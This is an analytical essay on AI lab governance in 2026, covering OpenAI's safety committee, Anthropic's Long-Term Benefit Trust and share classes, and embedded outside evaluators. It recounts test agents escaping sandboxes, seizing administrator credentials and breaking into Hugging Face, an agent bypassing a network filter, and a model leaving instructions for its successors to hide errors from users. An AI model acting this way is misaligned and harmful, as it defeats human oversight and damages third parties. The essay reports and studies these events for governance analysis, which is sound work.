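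The committee had the right to stop Astra's release. *Path to Astra*, which sets out OpenAI's case for the release, does not mention the committee, so it does not establish whether the committee's members approved the model, asked for changes or raised no objection. No government had to approve the model. The Next Web (2026) reported that developers' cooperation with pre-release checks in the United States is voluntary, and that the European Commission's powers apply after a model is on the market. The committee's power to refuse was therefore the closest thing to an outside veto on Astra.

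Later in September, OpenAI shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) attributed the decision to the company, which could mean its executives, the committee or both. The decision shows that OpenAI is willing to hold back a model, but not that the committee can require this.

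### From the message board to Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a veto over releases would not have applied to it. The important decisions were about training runs and tests, and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows how staff made several of them.

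The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that mostly had no internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network that supplied software packages. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found it and added their own notes, and Artifactory became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time. The people running the training could presumably have stopped it, but it continued. OpenAI's report does not mention anyone telling the committee.

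On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route through the network. The agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory the day before. The on-call staff could have recommended halting the evaluation, but advised that this "was not required". This is the clearest case of someone considering a stop and deciding against it. The decision was of obvious interest to a safety committee, but it was left to the on-call staff, and again there is no sign that the committee heard of it.

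The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it on 27 June. The report does not mention anyone asking the committee to approve the restart.

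**8–13 July.** Within a day, agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. On 10 July, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them. The break-in began the next day, and in under 13 hours the agents went from running code in a single server process to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters. Staff could still have ended the tests at any time, but they didn't know what was happening. OpenAI had automated monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on the evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

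Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own security tools raised an alert about its internal network on 19 July, and investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI then stopped the evaluation and spoke publicly about the incident on 21 July. The committee first appears in the record around this time. By 24 July, a spokesperson was saying that it had oversight of the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

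The committee may have known more than the public record shows. But even if somebody had told its members on 27 June, they could not have supervised the test hour by hour, and the agents took over the clusters faster than most boards can convene. The members could have helped earlier by setting standing conditions, such as requiring working monitors on every cyber test, or approval from outside the testing team before any restart after a breakout. The memorandum's reference to "development" arguably gave them that authority. Enforcing such rules would be ordinary monitoring in Aghion and Tirole's sense, so it need not discourage researchers' initiative.

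OpenAI has since adopted similar rules. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns. It describes no role for the committee in any of this, which makes sense for the 30-minute decision but less so for the restart.

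### Who paused the training

After the incident, OpenAI suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and Astra's capabilities. However, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said the pause was not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

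OpenAI says these measures involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. Neither that post nor *Path to Astra* says that the committee ordered, approved or ended a pause.

Another pause came in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on the 20th and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would suspend other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

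Management can evidently stop its own training, at considerable expense, when it decides to. These episodes don't show whether the committee could force a stop against management's wishes, or keep a run on hold after executives thought it safe to resume. The evidence of the committee's power is stronger for releases, where it has an explicit right and there have been two formal delays.

### Part-time members and a new director

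The committee had four members in late 2025, all of them part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff dedicated to helping them, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that the nonprofit had no staff working on AI safety research. He said the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization".

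If Taylor's description is right, the committee depends on the Group for most of what it knows about the Group. The Foundation has the means to change this. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and under the attorneys general's terms it makes the final decision on what resources it reasonably needs. A shortage of staff would therefore be partly the Foundation's choice.

The OpenAI Foundation announced that it had appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He adds expertise in alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

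Christiano is a non-voting observer on the Group's board. He can hear about a planned training run and object to it, but he can vote only on the Foundation's board and the committee. His appointment gives the Foundation a second director outside the Group's board. It probably makes it harder for executives to get a weak test result past the committee, but it does not give the committee its own investigators.

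The Foundation's other recent appointments did less to increase its independence. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY joined both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both men run companies that are OpenAI customers, which may create a conflict of interest.

### The critics' case and California's suit

Lawyers and advocates at Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote Not For Private Gain's September report, which reviewed twenty of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. They rated five as met and eight as presumably met. They counted the power to halt releases as met based on Kolter's testimony. They thought OpenAI might have breached three others: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the Foundation adequate resources and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. They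 left the annual mission report undecided because OpenAI had not yet published the first one, which was due by about late October.

Critics base their charge about the mission-only rule on the attack, which they argue was foreseeable and avoidable and calls into question whether the company puts safety first. But the rule binds directors, and there is no evidence that directors made the decisions of 27 June or 7 July. This weakens the charge but also exposes a gap in the rule, which does little about decisions made by staff, such as an on-call engineer working on a Saturday.

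The critics have firmer evidence about OpenAI's written policies. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promised to review the document at least once a year and update it before any model reached a Critical level, but it declared Astra Critical without having done so. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB-53 and a European code. Violating that framework can bring legal penalties, but it mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers internal use. The legally enforceable commitments are therefore weakest for models used internally, like the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework.

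OpenAI concedes that the incident "should never have occurred" and that early signals should have led to a faster response. It attributes the failure to previously unknown software flaws, missing monitors, poor escalation and training that had rewarded some of the behaviour. It cites the pauses as proof that it will slow down when necessary. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour, but limited their review to 7–13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period excludes the May sightings and the advice of 27 June.

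The critics and OpenAI agree on most of the dates, but neither has provided much evidence about the committee. The critics do not know whether anyone informed it before the attack, and OpenAI states in its report only in general terms that the committee provides independent oversight. Minutes, or a list of what its members received and when, would do much to settle the question.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took the matter to court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. The complaint alleges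 that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, which conflicts with OpenAI's earlier account that its own alert started the investigation and that it then contacted Hugging Face.

In 2025, Bonta's office obtained regular meetings and a promise of timely information. It now claims it cannot get a full account of the incidents even with subpoenas. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and it names as defendants both the Foundation and the company the Foundation is supposed to oversee. If the state wins an injunction, a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI trains and tests its models, including those it never intends to release.

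## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to choose most of its directors. The trust's members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also direct the company it controls. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

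### Five trustees and one share

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust holds the only Class T share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit pointed out, so they would need directors willing to do it.

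In late October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi considers this group a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

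The trust once had more expertise in safety. Jason Matheny left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, left in April 2024. Neither had been replaced by the end of May, as Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Trustees who cannot judge a safety test themselves have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to interpret it.

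The trust gained its right to appoint directors in stages. Stein-Perlman obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and discussed it in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*. Under the charter, the last stage, which would let the trust elect a majority of the board, would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TIME reported that Anthropic raised $7 billion in the year to mid-2024, so the trust could probably elect a majority by the end of 2025.

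The trust took longer to use that right. The software executive Jay Kreps held one of its seats for about two years. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, hold three others. The trust's appointees apparently became a majority in the spring of 2026, but Kreps resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

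The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter at the time allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trust was therefore entitled to choose a majority of the board while Amodei held the tie-breaking vote.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes.

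| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but no more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
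| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

Anthropic's seven founders own the Founder LLC, and each has one vote in it, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. A majority decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people can decide almost any shareholder vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares.

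Each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep this power, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A founder loses it by leaving, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

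The trust kept its four board seats after the listing, but investors lost the seat they had filled separately. Previously, holders of voting preferred shares, mostly earlier investors, elected one director and common shareholders elected two. Now holders of Class F and Class A shares elect all three together, and the founders can outvote everyone else.

Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Controlled companies do not need an independent committee for nominations and governance. KSL reported that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust was intended to make the board more independent of management, but it has allowed an executive to join a committee that would otherwise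 have had to exclude her.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Liddell and Narasimhan. The trust chose both and can remove them, which should make them attentive to its concerns. KSL's account of the filing does not mention any power for the committee to halt a release, a power that OpenAI's committee has.

After the Class F share ends, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the elected directors at one annual meeting. The Class T share has no expiry date, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Until then, the trust shares power with people who can outvote it on most other matters.

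### Who can overrule the trust

Stein-Perlman objected in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. He argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

The trust's designers deliberately included a stockholder override. Morley and colleagues, lawyers who worked on the trust, defended the override in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a check on the trustees and a protection for stockholders. The supermajority required for an override would increase over time, because there would be more experience with the trust and more powerful technology would call for a firmer commitment. They called the whole arrangement a "modest experiment".

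There is a good case for some override because the trustees choose their own successors and answer to no owner. If they became incompetent or were captured by a faction, nobody else could easily correct them. But an override could also be used to remove competent trustees for doing their job. Its effect depends on who holds the votes and how many votes it requires.

The charter Stein-Perlman read protected the trust better than he had feared. Under it, changing the trust's powers required the approval of at least 75% of the directors and a special stockholder vote. On a full board of seven, 75% means six directors, so any two could block a change, and the trust elects four. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), an automated summary, lists 75% of the voting power as one way to pass the stockholder vote and majorities among the founders and preferred shareholders as another.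 Stein-Perlman still worried that the trust agreement, a separate contract Anthropic had not published, might contain an easier way to change the trust's powers.

According to loops, by October 2026 the charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement. As thezvi reads the registration statement, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

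| Change | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Electing or removing the trust's directors | The trust alone |
| Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock | The trust, plus a supermajority of several share classes (pre-listing charter, as loops describes it) |
| Changing the trust's powers in the charter | 75% of the directors and a special stockholder vote (charter of 2024) |
| Changing the trust itself | A supermajority of stockholders (design of 2023) |
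| Overruling the trust after the listing | The founders and employees together (thezvi's reading) |

The 2024 charter called the special stockholder vote the "Transfer Approval Threshold", which suggests that transferring the Class T share to a new holder required that vote too. The registration statement also allows for the share passing to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if that happened.

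Stein-Perlman's objection is now fairly weak as a warning about outside investors. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but their Class N shares have no general vote. Public shareholders have votes but cannot outvote the founders. The objection still applies to insiders, because the people who build and sell the models can apparently overrule the body that is supposed to check them.

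Employees might not side with the founders. They receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who pledged the most have the most influence. Those employees probably care about Anthropic's mission and would not personally profit from the pledged shares, but a fall in the share price would leave less for their chosen charities.

OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision by threatening to resign. Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to win a similar dispute by voting, which would do less damage to the company. The trust's designers could fairly argue that no trust can govern a developer against the wishes of its founders and most of its staff, so allowing a formal override gives up little real authority. If so, the trust can restrain the founders mainly when it can win over employees, and it will need to explain its actions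 publicly, and do so better than OpenAI's directors did.

### If the trustees oppose a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks, and the trustees think its safeguards are inadequate. They could respond in several ways. The times in the table are estimates, except for the length of the vacancy.

| What the trustees can do | Time | What management can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
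| Ask for the test results and advise against the release | A few days | Continue preparing; decide which results to show them |
| Ask the trust's directors to call a board vote | Days to a week | Lobby the directors, or release the model before they meet |
| Fill an empty seat to avoid a tied vote | Days with a candidate ready; Kreps's seat stayed empty for over four months | Rely on the chief executive's casting vote, if the listed company kept that rule |
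| Replace directors who will not act | A day for the decision, probably weeks to find successors | Release the model; ask employees to help overrule the trust |
| Have a board majority order a halt or dismiss the chief executive | Hours once the majority exists | Comply, or appeal to staff, customers and investors |

The trustees first need to know about the release. According to CNA, they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. The charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Offering a model to customers on servers that Anthropic controls would probably not count as a transfer.

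If all four directors the trust chose agree with it about a release, a single board meeting is enough. If they do not, the trustees probably cannot replace them before the release date. Any replacements would also know less about the model and would have to decide within days of joining the board. The trust's influence over a particular release therefore depends mostly on which directors it chose months or years earlier.

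A public dispute would also affect employees' wealth. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. OpenAI's staff worried about one planned share sale in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff can see on any trading day how much a boardroom crisis costs them. Those who have already sold shares have less to lose by backing the trust.

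Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to develop image and video generators, partly to save compute for research and safety. The Straits Times attributes these decisions to the company, not the trust. The trustees may have supported them, but the decisions do not show whether the trust could impose one that management opposed.

### The February 2026 policy rewrite

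Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a more capable model needs. In February 2026 the company rewrote it and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Under the previous version, the directors had to approve changes and consult the trust, but did not need its consent. There is no public sign that the trustees, or the directors they had chosen, objected.

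The trustees may have agreed. If Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful rival could take the lead, and an independent trustee could reasonably conclude that this would make the world less safe. Their apparent silence is therefore poor evidence that they were powerless, but it does show that having the trust does not protect any particular safety commitment. The trust has power over who the directors are, and those directors can approve a weaker policy.

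The rewrite also gave the trust more information. The trust can receive regular safety briefings, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the trustees became more likely to know when to intervene, but at the same time they lost a written rule for when a pause was due. They now have to judge that themselves and persuade their directors to accept their judgement.

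On the day of the listing, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The commitment in the registration statement is narrower. According to thezvi, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. The two commitments are consistent if Amodei meant delaying individual models, but shareholders, employees and trustees could easily disagree about what he promised.

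### Compute that Anthropic must pay for anyway

Anthropic also has to be able to afford a pause. It disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in an amended filing of 2 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Nearly all of that is for compute and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion is due within twelve months.

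Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. Under these contracts, it owes Google $111 billion, Amazon Web Services $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi quotes. It has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller suppliers, Nscale and Lambda.

Before Anthropic signs one of these contracts, it can save the price of the chips by deciding to train a smaller model. Afterwards it has to pay for them whether or not it uses them, so a halt saves little and still delays the revenue that the model would have brought in. The contracts therefore give directors a stronger financial reason to carry on, even if they are just as worried as before.

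Anthropic could still afford to delay a single model. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79.4 billion from the listing. Together, these would cover three years of payments at the coming year's rate, before salaries and other costs. A lasting slowdown would be much harder. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in the next twelve months. The total commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate, so the contracts make sense only if Anthropic keeps growing quickly. As thezvi reads the filing, its plan for growth depends on AI systems that improve their successors, the kind of work a cautious board might most want to slow.

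In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave after paying about $3.75 billion more. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, could withdraw the capacity just as quickly.

Trustees who want a long pause to remain possible would therefore have to influence these contracts before Anthropic signs them. The examples loops gives of actions that require advance notice to the trust are transferring a capable model and transferring a majority of the shares, not buying compute.

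## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee depend heavily on company staff for what they know about a model. In the autumn of 2026, both companies agreed to let outside specialists work inside them as embedded evaluators. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic says it cannot publish all the relevant evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see much of that evidence and publish their conclusions.

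### What a test of the finished model misses

Developers used to call in outside testers shortly before a release. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic this way. METR had access for ten business days through an API, the interface programmers use to send queries to a model, and gave the model five tasks (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

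A tester in this position sees the model's answers but not the training that produced them. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found in earlier work with OpenAI that models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to game the tests of its alignment. Someone with the training data could check, as John Steidley of Palisade Research pointed out about tests of whether models resist being shut down (TecnoAndroid, *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*).

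Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to assess whole training runs. They would examine checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the model's recorded attempts at tasks, the signals that rewarded it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. This could reveal behaviour that a tester who saw only the finished model might miss. OpenAI found, for example, that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

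Testing before release also misses models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He proposed embedded evaluators as a first step, and Anthropic committed to them whether or not anyone else did. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

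On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

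The Accord probably changed little about board committees at the two companies. OpenAI already had a safety committee, and Anthropic described one in its October filing. The promise of an outside auditor was potentially more important, but both companies have so far chosen their own evaluators.

### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open in them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

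Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

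OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

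The table compares the terms as the companies, the evaluators and the press have described them. A dash means that these accounts give no detail.

| Agreement | People | Duration | Systems open and closed | Choice of interviewees | Publication rights | Redactions | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six | — | Open: internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams. Closed: customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | No approval needed | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | None announced |
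| OpenAI and Apollo | Six | Four months | Open: relevant code, data, training records and checkpoints. Closed: internal Slack; material withheld for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | None announced |
| OpenAI and METR | — | — | Open: checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one run. Closed: internal Slack; other runs in the first phase | — | Can publish findings | Confidential information | None announced |
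| OpenAI and Transluce | — | — | Open: approved models and safety documents. Closed: internal Slack | OpenAI approves the researchers | Can publish findings | Confidential information | None announced |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | Open: "deep access" to internal models and systems. Closed: internal Slack | — | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings | Confidential information | None announced |

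An evaluator who finds a dangerous training run can warn the company's staff and, later, the public. A public warning can make it more embarrassing for the company to continue the run, but the ability to warn is not control as Rosenbacke and colleagues define it.

Apollo's terms also restrict how it can use information from employees. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

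### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics said on the day of the announcement that OpenAI's terms fell well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer not on the list could not discuss a complaint about management with Apollo without management knowing.

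Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI says there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

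OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they may well satisfy the Accord but not Altman's pledge. He also considers the four organisations good choices and welcomes the work, which nobody forced OpenAI to commission.

The critics are right that OpenAI's assessors do not have the access Altman promised, because unlike ordinary employees, they cannot message colleagues without asking for approval. OpenAI's reply is a reason to start with a limited pilot, and the access may grow, but the reply does not refute this criticism.

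### Three dismissals

In October, between the pledge and the four agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was negotiating with other companies over limits on models whose reasoning humans cannot monitor. Wang co-led the programme that develops OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

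Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They deny leaking information for a news article about less monitorable models and dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed. Korbak says the rules were still being written during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni says that directors and senior executives knew of his work with other companies, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

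The allegation against Wang concerned an executive's email. She says she was given access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. The three also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

According to their letter, they were accused of mishandling confidential information. The letter is their own account and does not quote OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them. AI companies do have reason to worry about leaks, and an employee who helps an outside investigator will often come close to breaching confidentiality.

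But even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, its staff now have cause to be careful about what they tell evaluators. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to honour Altman's pledge and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The Safety and Security Committee has no known power over staffing, but it could arguably treat the rules for talking to evaluators as a safety practice and insist on clearer ones.

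### What evaluators have found so far

METR has tested the value of deep access most thoroughly at Anthropic. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR said a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

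METR published two more assessments of Anthropic on 5 November, drawing on interviews with Anthropic employees and internal data the company supplied over about eleven weeks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

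METR estimated that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The estimate included unreleased models, which a test before release would have missed. Employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. That figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, so METR's doubts about Anthropic's earlier survey also apply to it.

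In the second assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

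Readers cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, because publishing the details could worsen the risk METR was measuring. Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers at least know how much they must take on trust.

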